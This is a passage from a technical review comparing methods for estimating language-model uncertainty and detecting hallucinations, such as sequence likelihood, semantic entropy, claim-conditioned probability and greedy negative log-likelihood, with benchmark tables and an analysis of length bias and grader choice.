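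Here $n_c$ of the $K$ samples fall in group $c$. The likelihoods are raw rather than length-normalized, and the group totals do not have to add up to 1. If all the samples for a question agree, the formula in the *Nature* paper gives 0. This one gives 0.11 if the group's total likelihood is 0.9 and 4.6 if it is 0.01, and long answers can easily have a total that low. The results below therefore may not hold for the *Nature* version.

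### Question answering

The table gives the PRR for Stable LM first and Mistral second. SAR ("shifting attention to relevance") is a sampling-based score that gives more weight to tokens that carry the meaning and to samples that resemble the others. The degree matrix is the similarity score of Lin and colleagues, with an entailment model (NLI) comparing the samples. Claim-conditioned probability is a corrected form of likelihood that needs no samples, and it is explained below with the results for single claims.

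| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.35 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.48 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.24 / 0.29 | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.31 | 0.41 / 0.43 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.21 / 0.29 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.48 | 0.35 / 0.43 |
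| SAR | 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.48 |
| Degree matrix (NLI) | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.35 / 0.41 | 0.27 / 0.34 | 0.40 / 0.44 |
| P(True) | −0.01 / −0.06 | 0.13 / −0.12 | −0.29 / 0.07 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 0.03 / −0.03 |

Vashurin and colleagues rank likelihood among the five best scores overall, along with claim-conditioned probability, SAR, the word overlap between samples, and HUQ-MD, a hybrid that combines token probabilities with the model's internal states. Their averages are within about 0.01 of one another, so the order of these five means little.

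Likelihood did best on MMLU, where it ranked first for Stable LM and second for Mistral. This makes sense because the answer to a multiple-choice question is one of a few fixed options, so paraphrases rarely arise. Sampling then gives only a noisy estimate of probabilities that the model already provides exactly.

Likelihood also beat semantic entropy by 0.02 to 0.05 with both models on CoQA and TriviaQA, the two datasets on which Kuhn and colleagues first reported semantic entropy's gains. But the degree matrix beat likelihood on these datasets by 0.02 to 0.09, so comparing samples by meaning can help with short answers, though the benefit seems to depend on how the score uses the comparison.

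Vashurin and colleagues report that likelihood lags substantially behind the best methods on GSM8K. That is fair for Stable LM, where likelihood scored 0.35 and HUQ-MD 0.50, but with Mistral likelihood trailed the leader by only 0.06. A weaker result is unsurprising because every uncertain choice of wording in a solution of a hundred tokens or more lowers the likelihood, while the grader marks only the final number. The two leading methods on GSM8K, HUQ-MD and claim-conditioned probability, do not draw samples. The degree matrix, which uses samples, did worse than likelihood with both models.

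The results are inconclusive about whether to normalize by length. On GSM8K, normalization raised the PRR from 0.35 to 0.43 for Stable LM but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.31 for Mistral.

### Summaries and translations

Likelihood had an average PRR of 0.12 for Stable LM and 0.18 for Mistral across XSum and the two translation sets, using both graders for each. Semantic entropy averaged 0.25 and 0.23, the degree matrix 0.26 and 0.25, and SAR 0.26 for both models. Likelihood is more clearly worse than the other methods here than anywhere else in the benchmark, but much of the gap depends on XSum and on the choice of grader.

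On XSum, under AlignScore, likelihood scored −0.09 and 0.06, about as good as random rejection, while the degree matrix scored 0.30 with both models. But the summaries had average AlignScores of only 0.03 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all of them counted as bad, so the detectors were mostly ranking bad summaries against each other. Under ROUGE-L, conditional pointwise mutual information, which compares an output's probability with and without the prompt, scored highest for Stable LM, at 0.61, even though it did worse than random on three of the four question sets.

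A partial re-run on newer models reversed the XSum result. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) tested six of the scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Likelihood reached 0.33 and 0.35, while none of the three sampling-based scores exceeded 0.09. The grading seems to have changed as well as the models. The paper describes AlignScore as comparing each summary with the source article, whereas the earlier benchmark compared it with the reference summary. A summary can be faithful to the article but make a different point from the reference, and faithfulness to the article is the more relevant test for hallucination detection.

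The choice of grader mattered just as much in translation. Under COMET, likelihood beat semantic entropy in three of the four combinations of model and dataset and trailed by 0.01 in the other. Under AlignScore, likelihood trailed semantic entropy in all four, and the degree matrix scored 0.21 to 0.31, far ahead of both. AlignScore and the degree matrix each use a trained model to compare meanings, so they may share some errors.

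### Output length

Vashurin and colleagues also sorted the outputs of both models, from all seven datasets, into seven groups by length, with roughly equal numbers in each. These are some of the PRRs, with AlignScore as the grader:

| Characters | Sequence likelihood | Length-normalized likelihood | Semantic entropy | SAR | Degree matrix (NLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
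| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Likelihood does better than the sampling-based scores on the shortest answers and far worse on the longest. The degree matrix overtakes it between the 3–6 and 7–24 groups, at about the length of a name. Semantic entropy overtakes it between the 7–24 and 25–85 groups, where answers grow from phrases into sentences. Vashurin and colleagues therefore recommend scores based on token probabilities for short answers and sampling-based scores for long ones.

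The groups differ in task as well as length, so a PRR that falls with length could reflect either difference. Judging by the reference lengths, the shortest outputs are mostly multiple-choice answers, the next groups are mostly answers to TriviaQA and CoQA questions, and the longest are mostly translations, summaries and mathematical solutions.

Mixing tasks within a group can also inflate PRR. The degree matrix has PRRs of 0.77 and 0.78 for outputs between 86 and 210 characters, but never exceeds 0.31 on XSum and the translation sets individually under the same grader. This is probably because the summaries average below 0.1 on AlignScore and the translations above 0.8, so a detector can get a high PRR in a mixed group by giving summaries higher uncertainty than translations. Agreement among samples should separate the two well, because the source sentence determines most of a translation,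 while a summary could pick out many different points. This does not help a user find the bad translations in a set of translations. GSM8K also does not fit the pattern, since it has the longest outputs and the degree matrix did worse than likelihood on it.

A better test is to compare outputs of different lengths within one task. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin and colleagues found that likelihood assigns more uncertainty to longer outputs, as expected, while length-normalized likelihood and mean token entropy assign less. Translation quality hardly changed with length, so both biases are errors for translation. On GSM8K, longer solutions were less accurate, so a detector should keep the part of the trend that reflects this drop in accuracy.

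Their correction fits a straight line to the uncertainty scores $u$ of a set of outputs with lengths $L$, and subtracts its prediction from each new score:

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha L + \beta)$$

If the negative log-likelihood of translations rises from zero by 0.2 per token, a 20-token translation that scores 3.5 is 0.5 below the trend line, and a 10-token translation that scores 3.0 is 1.0 above it. Subtracting the trend therefore makes the short translation look more doubtful than the long one, even though its raw score is lower. Where quality also depends on length, a second line, fitted to graded outputs, adds back the part of the trend that reflects quality.

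On GSM8K the correction changed the PRRs as follows:

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.30 → 0.38 | 0.25 → 0.36 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.34 → 0.40 | 0.29 → 0.40 |
| Average negative log-likelihood of samples | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.39 → 0.40 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.39 → 0.39 |

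Before the correction, sampling-based methods had a small lead with both models. Afterwards, mean token entropy, which needs only one answer, was ahead of them for Llama and level with them for Gemma. Raw likelihood gained little here but a lot in translation. For Llama on Finnish-to-English, graded by COMET, it rose from 0.19 to 0.47, compared with 0.46 for the best sampling-based method.

So at least part of the weakness of simple scores on long outputs is a bias that one regression can remove. The six scores did not include semantic entropy or the degree matrix, so it is unclear how much of their lead on long outputs would remain after this correction.

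### P(True) and verbalized confidence

P(True) had a PRR of 0.13 or less in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, and below zero in four of them. The exception was Stable LM on GSM8K, at 0.29. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that the models were too small to recognise the gaps in their knowledge. The prompt may also be partly responsible, since the researchers used the basic form of P(True), which had done poorly for Kadavath and colleagues even with a much larger model.

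The LM-Polygraph benchmark tested verbalized confidence on the assistant versions of the two models and on GPT-4o-mini, using only the text each model returned. It used the prompts of Tian and colleagues on three of the question sets. In each case, the table compares the best score from five numerical prompts with the best sampling-based score, so choosing the best favours both sides equally.

| | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
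|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, verbalized | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini, sampling | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, verbalized | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, sampling | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Stable LM 2 12B Chat, verbalized | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Stable LM 2 12B Chat, sampling | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

Sampling did best on CoQA and TriviaQA with every model. On MMLU, verbalized confidence did better for two models and tied for the third. No single prompt was best in every case. For GPT-4o-mini, the two-stage prompt that asks for several guesses scored highest on MMLU, with 0.44, but only 0.19 on CoQA. Expressing confidence in words instead of numbers did even worse for the same model, with scores of 0.13, 0.26 and 0.23 on the three datasets.

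These experiments did not include likelihood, so they can't show whether verbalized confidence beats it. With likelihood, the base versions of Mistral and Stable LM scored 0.47 and 0.52 on MMLU, well above the verbalized figures here, but those results came from different models and prompts. Stable LM's accuracy on MMLU also ranged from 0.43 to 0.56 depending on the prompt used to elicit confidence, so even the detectors in this table did not all score the same answers.

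### Single claims

A biography may contain twenty facts of which two are false, and a score for the whole text does not show which ones. One way to score a single claim is to multiply the probabilities of the tokens that express it. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) argues that this product mixes three kinds of uncertainty. The model may be unsure which fact to mention next, which word to use for it, or what the fact is, and only the last kind suggests an error.

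Their claim-conditioned probability tries to isolate that part. For each word, the program takes the ten most probable alternatives and puts each in place of the original. An entailment model then compares the two versions of the claim. If the new version entails the original, the alternative counts as the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, it counts as a rival fact. If it does neither, the program assumes that the model was about to mention something else and ignores it. The score for the word is

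$$\text{CCP} = \frac{\text{probability of alternatives with the same meaning}}{\text{probability of those with the same meaning} + \text{probability of rival facts}}$$

where the original word counts among those with the same meaning. Suppose a model has written "She graduated in" and continues with "painting", at a probability of 0.3. The alternatives are "art" at 0.1, "acting" at 0.1 and "1950" at 0.4. The likelihood of "painting" is only 0.3, mainly because the model might have given the year instead. If the entailment model accepts "art" as equivalent, the claim-conditioned probability is (0.3 + 0.1)/(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 0.8. The program multiplies these values over the words of the claim, counts function words such as "the" as 1, and subtracts the product from 1 to get an uncertainty score.

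Fadeeva and colleagues found that this took only 8% longer to run than plain likelihood in a test on 100 biographies, or 3% longer with a smaller entailment model, not counting the time to extract the claims. On English biographies from three open models, they found AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.71, against 0.59 to 0.64 for likelihood. But the AUROC for Vicuna fell from 0.66 to 0.59, no better than likelihood, when they gave the entailment model the whole preceding part of the sentence instead of only the words of the claim. They seem to have chosen such settings using the same biographies on which they report results.

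The LM-Polygraph benchmark repeated the test with new biographies of 100 people per model and language. GPT-4 labelled the claims, agreeing with human labels in 98% of a sample of English claims and 89% in the other three languages. Vashurin and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Model and language | Likelihood | Length-normalized likelihood | P(True) | Claim-conditioned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
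| Mistral 7B, English | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Jais 13B, English | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Yi 6B, Chinese | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Claim-conditioned probability beat likelihood in all five rows, by 0.03 to 0.13, and the only other score to match it was P(True) in Chinese. These are substantial gains for a method that needs no samples and no training on labelled answers. Vashurin and colleagues included no sampling-based scores in the comparison because they consider sampled texts too divergent to match claim by claim. Farquhar and colleagues had already avoided this problem by generating questions about each claim, but their method takes many more model calls.

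Fadeeva is also a lead author of the benchmark, so a test by another group is useful. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) labelled 18,785 short units of text, mostly one or two words each, in biographies written by ChatGPT. When they computed the scores with Llama 3 8B, likelihood and claim-conditioned probability both had an AUROC of 0.57. Claim-conditioned probability had a larger area under the precision-recall curve, at 0.25 compared with 0.17 for likelihood and about 0.15 for guessing.

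This is a weak test of either score, because Llama was rating text that ChatGPT had written. Llama's probabilities partly measure how far its own style and choice of facts differ from ChatGPT's, and both LM-Polygraph and Fadeeva's team reject such set-ups for that reason. The best score, Focus, had an AUROC of 0.78. It scores only keywords and gives every other word zero. Yeh and colleagues had labelled neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct, so some of Focus's lead probably comes from recognising words that could hardly be false.

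## The likelihood of one greedy answer

In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, sequence likelihood did well on short answers, but no theory explained why one answer should be enough. Aichberger and colleagues offer one and test likelihood directly against semantic entropy. Their score, G-NLL, is the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer, summed over its tokens and not divided by length.

### Two scoring rules

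A scoring rule penalizes a forecaster based on the probabilities they state and what then happens. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probabilities they believe.

The logarithmic rule charges $-\log p(y')$ when outcome $y'$ occurs. If the answers come from the model's own distribution, the expected penalty is the Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x)$$

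Predictive entropy is the entropy over strings of words, and semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning. Both are sums over every possible answer, so researchers estimate them from samples.

The zero-one rule looks only at the forecaster's top choice. It charges 1 if something else happens and 0 otherwise, so the expected penalty is $1 - p(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the most likely answer. (The formula printed in the paper charges $1 - p(y^*)$ when $y^*$ occurs and nothing otherwise. Its expected value would be $p(y^*)(1 - p(y^*))$, so the standard rule is evidently the intended one.) Taking a logarithm keeps the order of the scores and gives

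$$M = -\log \max_y p(y \mid x)$$

Information theorists call this the min-entropy. It belongs to the family of Rényi entropies, $\frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_y p(y)^\alpha$, which approach the Shannon entropy as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and the min-entropy as $\alpha$ approaches infinity. The min-entropy is never larger than the Shannon entropy. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the Shannon entropy is 0.94 and the min-entropy is 0.69. Dividing the remaining 0.5 of the probability among more answers would raise the Shannon entropy but leave the min-entropy unchanged.

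Ignoring the other answers is reasonable if the user only sees the top one. If the model's probabilities were accurate and each fact had a single wording, $1 - p(y^*)$ would be the chance that the displayed answer is wrong, however the model spread the remaining probability. The argument is weaker when a fact has many wordings. One could instead apply the zero-one rule to groups of answers, which gives the probability of the largest group. Aichberger and colleagues define this measure but do not test it because it requires sampling. Their comparison with semantic entropy therefore changes both the scoring rule and the grouping by meaning.

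Under either rule, the full derivation has a second term, which measures how much the predictions of other models that fit the same training data would differ from this model's. Nobody can compute that term for a large language model, so researchers drop it. The remaining term measures how spread out the model's probability is across possible answers.

Finding $y^*$ exactly is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ strings of ten tokens. Greedy decoding approximates it:

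$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \max_{y_t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer. If the top first token has a probability of 0.55 but its best continuation has a probability of only 0.3, the greedy answer has a likelihood of 0.165. Another first token with a probability of 0.45, followed by a continuation with a probability of 1, would give an answer with a likelihood of 0.45.

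### How many samples each measure needs

Aichberger and colleagues also prove a theorem about sample sizes. It gives a number of samples $N$ that is enough to estimate each measure to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The samples come from a distribution $q$, which may be the model's own distribution $p$ or, for example, a version at lower temperature. For the min-entropy, one sample close to the top is enough:

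$$N \ge \frac{C_\epsilon}{P_\epsilon} \log \frac{1}{\delta}$$

Here $P_\epsilon$ is the total probability of all answers whose log-likelihood is within $\epsilon$ of the best, and $C_\epsilon$ is $P_\epsilon$ divided by the same total under $q$. For the Shannon entropy of the strings, the sufficient number is

$$N \ge \frac{(b-a)^2 C^2}{2\epsilon^2} \log \frac{2}{\delta}$$

where every log-likelihood lies between $a$ and $b$, and $C$ is an upper limit on $p(y)/q(y)$.

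When the samples come from the model itself, both correction factors are 1. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, six samples are then enough to estimate the min-entropy if the near-best answers together have half the probability. The formula for the entropy gives about 2,950 samples if the log-likelihoods range from −20 to 0.

That contrast exaggerates the practical difference. Both formulas give a sufficient number of samples, and the second assumes the worst case, so estimating entropy may take far fewer samples than it suggests. The second formula also applies to entropy over strings, while semantic entropy is usually computed over only a few groups. For sentence-length answers, the near-best wordings might hold only 1% of the probability, and estimating the min-entropy would then take 300 samples.

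The theorem applies to random samples, so the support for greedy decoding comes from a simulation. Aichberger and colleagues generated 2,000 artificial distributions over four-token answers with a vocabulary of 20, which let them find the highest answer probability by checking every string. Greedy decoding usually came close to that maximum, whereas the entropy estimates still varied considerably with several samples.

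### The experiment

The experiment covers six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion. Falcon Mamba is a state-space model, whereas most language models are transformers. Each model answers questions from TriviaQA, SVAMP and NQ-Open, once in short phrases and once in full sentences.

The short answers are graded twice, once by word overlap (correct if the F1 score is above 0.5) and once by Llama 3.1 70B. The sentence-length answers are graded only by Llama 3.1 70B. This gives three settings per model and 18 in total, each averaged over the three datasets. The sampling-based methods use ten samples, at whichever of three temperatures works best on held-out questions from each dataset. The greedy likelihood has nothing to tune, so only the sampling-based methods can benefit from this search.

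The average AUROC is 0.721 for the greedy likelihood, 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, 0.703 for the length-normalized version and 0.690 for semantic entropy with raw likelihoods. The greedy likelihood leads in 13 of the 18 settings, and five of those leads are statistically significant.

Averaging the six models separately for each grader and answer format gives a less even picture:

| Answers and grader | Greedy likelihood | Discrete semantic entropy | Lead |
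|---|---|---|---|
| Short, word overlap | 0.826 | 0.807 | 0.019 |
| Short, model grader | 0.720 | 0.709 | 0.011 |
| Sentences, model grader | 0.617 | 0.606 | 0.011 |

The lead on short answers shrinks by nearly half when the answers are graded by a model rather than by the word-overlap rule, perhaps because answer length affects both overlap and likelihood.

On sentences, the average lead depends entirely on the base versions of Llama:

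| Sentence-length answers | Greedy likelihood | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.649 | 0.600 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 0.649 | 0.571 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B, base | 0.612 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.615 | 0.609 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.562 | 0.600 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.615 | 0.629 |

Discrete semantic entropy scores 0.015 higher on average than the greedy likelihood for the three instruction-tuned models, which are closer to the assistants that people use. The largest of the three is also the only model for which the greedy likelihood does not lead in any setting. On that model's short answers, length-normalized semantic entropy scores 0.799 and the greedy likelihood 0.792 when answers are graded by word overlap, and 0.709 and 0.699 when they are graded by a model.

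The greedy likelihood's lead over discrete semantic entropy also varies by dataset, and most of it comes from TriviaQA. Over all 18 settings, the greedy likelihood averages 0.725 against 0.692 on TriviaQA and 0.768 against 0.759 on SVAMP. On NQ-Open it is slightly behind, at 0.669 against 0.671.

When a system rejects the most doubtful fifth of its answers, 72.9% of the rest are correct with the greedy likelihood and 71.8% with discrete semantic entropy, so the choice matters little. On short answers, the greedy likelihood would be preferable even if the two performed equally well, because it takes no extra generation. But the experiment leaves out P(True), verbalized confidence and the degree matrix. The degree matrix beat likelihood on TriviaQA in the LM-Polygraph benchmark.

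A later paper from the same laboratory reports less favourable results for the score. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 scores on question answering and averaged the results over several model graders. The greedy likelihood was among the best three in 38% of cases, compared with 56% for length-normalized semantic entropy and 13% for length-normalized likelihood, reported as perplexity.

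### Which answer to score

The greedy likelihood has no settings, but a researcher who uses "the model's probability" as a baseline still has to choose which answer to compute it from. Aichberger and colleagues compared the likelihoods of single answers produced in different ways on TriviaQA. The greedy answer gave a much better score than a randomly sampled one.

One reason to use the likelihood of the greedy answer is that a random sample may contain a different answer from the one being evaluated. Suppose the greedy answer is "Canberra", with a likelihood of 0.6, and the sample is "Sydney", with a likelihood of 0.3. Using the sample's likelihood halves the score of the correct answer. Even when the sampled answer is also Canberra, it may be worded unusually and therefore have a low likelihood.

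Beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step, usually finds a more likely answer than greedy decoding. If the zero-one argument is right, beam search should improve the score. With five beams, the average AUROC under word overlap rose slightly on short answers, from 0.826 to 0.832. On sentences it fell from 0.617 to 0.572, below discrete semantic entropy at 0.583. Beam search changed the graded answers as well as the scores, so the drop isn't a clean test of the theory, but it doesn't support using beam search on long answers.

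### A contrary result

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) found that likelihood was much worse than semantic entropy at detecting hallucinations. The paper aims to estimate semantic entropy from fewer samples. If only two answers are sampled and both are "Canberra", the discrete version of semantic entropy is 0, however unsure the model may be. The paper's Bayesian estimator begins with a range of possible probabilities for each group of answers with the same meaning and updates it with the sample counts. It then rules out any case in which a group's probability is below the total likelihood of its distinct sampled wordings. If two wordings of "Canberra" have likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.2, that group must have a probability of at least 0.6. The final score is the average entropy over the remaining cases.

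The tests used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B on four question sets, with word overlap as the grader. Averaged over these 12 combinations, the AUROCs were:

| | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Sequence likelihood, no extra samples | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With five samples, every version of semantic entropy beat likelihood in all 12 combinations. Ciosek and colleagues took the likelihood from an answer generated at a temperature of 0.1 because the test procedure they adopted did not include greedy decoding. This can hardly explain the gap, because answers generated at that temperature should be nearly greedy. For example, a model choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 would pick the first about 90% of the time.

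The two papers can be compared more closely on the three datasets they share. The table uses Aichberger and colleagues' results for short answers from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and Ciosek and colleagues' five-sample results for Llama 3.2 3B. Both groups graded the answers by word overlap.

| | TriviaQA | SVAMP | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.777 | 0.887 | 0.756 |
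| Discrete semantic entropy, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.775 | 0.860 | 0.732 |
| Likelihood, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.809 | 0.931 | 0.774 |
| Likelihood, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.614 | 0.647 | 0.627 |

The semantic entropy results agree closely despite the different models and numbers of samples, but the likelihood results differ by 0.15 to 0.28. This suggests that the difference comes from how the likelihood was computed rather than from the questions or the grader. The program may have recorded the token probabilities after the low temperature had sharpened them, which would push most of them close to 1 and distort the ranking.

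The one-sample results also suggest that the baseline was too weak. With a single sample, the Bayesian estimator's only information about a question is the likelihood of that sample, so it is in effect a likelihood score. Yet it averaged 0.70, against 0.64 for the likelihood of the nearly greedy answer. The decoding test on TriviaQA would lead one to expect the opposite. The Bayesian method does improve on discrete semantic entropy when samples are scarce, but its large lead over likelihood is weak evidence until the comparison is repeated with greedy answers.

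### Adding more answers

Other researchers have kept likelihood and added information from further answers. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, use the $K$ most likely answers, with probabilities $p_1 \ge \dots \ge p_K$, in a score they call PRO:

$$\text{PRO} = -\log p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

This is a lower bound on the Shannon entropy. It uses the exact contribution of the top $K$ answers and treats the remaining probability as if it belonged to answers as likely as the $K$-th, which is the highest probability they could have. With $K = 1$, it is the negative log-likelihood of the top answer. If the two best answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the bound is 0.69 for $K = 1$ and 0.95 for $K = 2$.

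PRO keeps only answers whose probability exceeds a threshold, so $K$ varies between questions. In tests with five models on TriviaQA, NQ and the science questions of SciQ, it had an average AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the likelihood of the top answer, 0.695 for the degree score and 0.618 for semantic entropy. The comparison is not quite fair to semantic entropy, because the answers came from diverse beam search, which deliberately makes them different. Such differences increase semantic entropy, which is read as a sign of doubt.

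PRO's average gain of 0.024 over likelihood is also uneven. Two of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA and on SciQ, account for two-thirds of it, and the average gain over the other 13 is 0.009. PRO also used about 100 graded answers for each combination to tune its threshold, while likelihood used no labels. And PRO needs ten generated answers, so it loses likelihood's main advantage of needing only one.

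Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, instead multiply the uncertainty of one answer by its disagreement with the samples:

$$u = u_{\text{info}}(y) \times \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \bigl(1 - g(y, y_i)\bigr)$$

The first factor can be the negative log-likelihood, raw or normalized, and $g$ is a similarity between 0 and 1 computed by a trained model. If the answer "Canberra" has a likelihood of 0.6 and six of ten samples agree with it, the score is 0.51 × 0.4, or 0.20. If the answer is "Sydney", with a likelihood of 0.3 and three matching samples, the score is 1.20 × 0.7, or 0.84. When every sample repeats the same mistake, the second factor is close to zero, so the score is low even if the answer's likelihood is also low.

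CoCoA's tests used the datasets of the LM-Polygraph benchmark with base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. These are PRRs averaged over the three models:

| | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Raw likelihood × disagreement | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Normalized likelihood | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Normalized likelihood × disagreement | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
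| Semantic entropy | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| SAR | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

The samples seem to add 0.12 on questions and 0.32 on translations when compared with raw likelihood, but they add 0.03 and 0.06 when compared with normalized likelihood. Normalized likelihood alone also beat all six purely sampling-based or entropy-based methods for every model and task. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes CoCoA as a strong upper bound for what such methods can achieve, but notes that it might require too much computation where response time is critical.

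### Length normalization on long answers

CoCoA's results favour normalization, with normalized likelihood ahead of raw likelihood in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. Aichberger and colleagues found the reverse in all 18 of their settings:

| Answers and grader | Raw greedy likelihood | Normalized greedy likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Short, word overlap | 0.826 | 0.815 |
| Short, model grader | 0.720 | 0.713 |
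| Sentences, model grader | 0.617 | 0.547 |

Averaged over all settings, normalization lowers AUROC from 0.721 to 0.691. This drop of 0.030 is twice the raw score's lead over discrete semantic entropy, so a study that used perplexity as its only likelihood baseline would have found that semantic entropy performed better on the same answers.

Length normalization removes the penalty on long answers but, as Zhao and colleagues point out, it assumes that uncertainty is unrelated to length. Aichberger and colleagues object that averaging dilutes the few improbable tokens, which carry most of the information. Suppose one sentence has five tokens with probability 0.99 and a one-token key fact with probability 0.5, while another has eleven tokens at 0.99 and a one-token key fact at 0.3. Their summed negative log-probabilities are 0.74 and 1.31, which correctly rank the second sentence as more uncertain.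 The averages are 0.12 and 0.11, which wrongly rank the first as more uncertain.

This explanation works when the extra words are nearly certain, as in a sentence that restates the question. It works less well for a translation or a summary, where many words have plausible alternatives and each such word lowers the raw likelihood. The experiment used only single sentences, so it does not show whether the explanation holds for longer text.

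How the answer was chosen may also have contributed to CoCoA's result. The scores in the table above are for the most likely of several random samples, not the greedy answer. Picking a sample by raw likelihood favours short outputs, including any that break off early, and raw likelihood then rates them as safe. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, raw likelihood was slightly ahead on the same question sets. The PRO results also favour raw likelihood, which scored 0.715 for the top answer against 0.646 for the average per token, although normalization helped Gemma 7B on all three datasets.

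Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, avoid both the sum and the average over the whole answer. They average the token probabilities within each word to get a word confidence $q_k$, and take the least confident pair of neighbouring words:

$$R = -\log \min_k \frac{q_k + q_{k+1}}{2}$$

Suppose a model writes "The treaty was signed in 1847" with a confidence of 0.95 in "in" and 0.3 in "1847". That pair averages 0.625, and the score is 0.47. Twenty more words written with high confidence would leave the score unchanged, but would raise the normalized likelihood and lower the raw likelihood.

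In tests with four instruction-tuned models on NQ, TriviaQA, SQuAD and CoQA, this word-pair score had an average AUROC of 0.787 with labels based on ROUGE-L. The probability of the least likely token had 0.748, semantic entropy with six samples about 0.74, and length-normalized likelihood 0.639. Qiao and colleagues label this normalized version G-NLL and do not include raw likelihood. On CoQA, normalized likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.37 for Llama 2 and 0.41 for Qwen 2.5, so more often than not it rated a right answer as more doubtful than a wrong one. The word-pair score's lead of 0.15 over this baseline does not show that word pairs improve on the raw sum.

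The same paper has two tests on longer text with human labels, which avoid the problem of comparing long answers with short references:

| | RAGTruth | FELM |
|---|---|---|
| Least confident word pair | 0.587 | 0.596 |
| Normalized likelihood | 0.473 | 0.573 |
| Least likely token | 0.428 | 0.490 |

RAGTruth contains answers, summaries and descriptions of data, and FELM contains open-ended responses on subjects including science and mathematics. In FELM, two scores that use the whole next-token distribution did better, at 0.63 and 0.65. The models in that test were scoring text they had not written, which probably weakened all the scores, as it did in the test on ChatGPT's biographies. Even so, no single-answer score here comes close to the 0.8 or more that greedy likelihood reached on short answers graded by word overlap.

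## How the grading of answers changes the ranking

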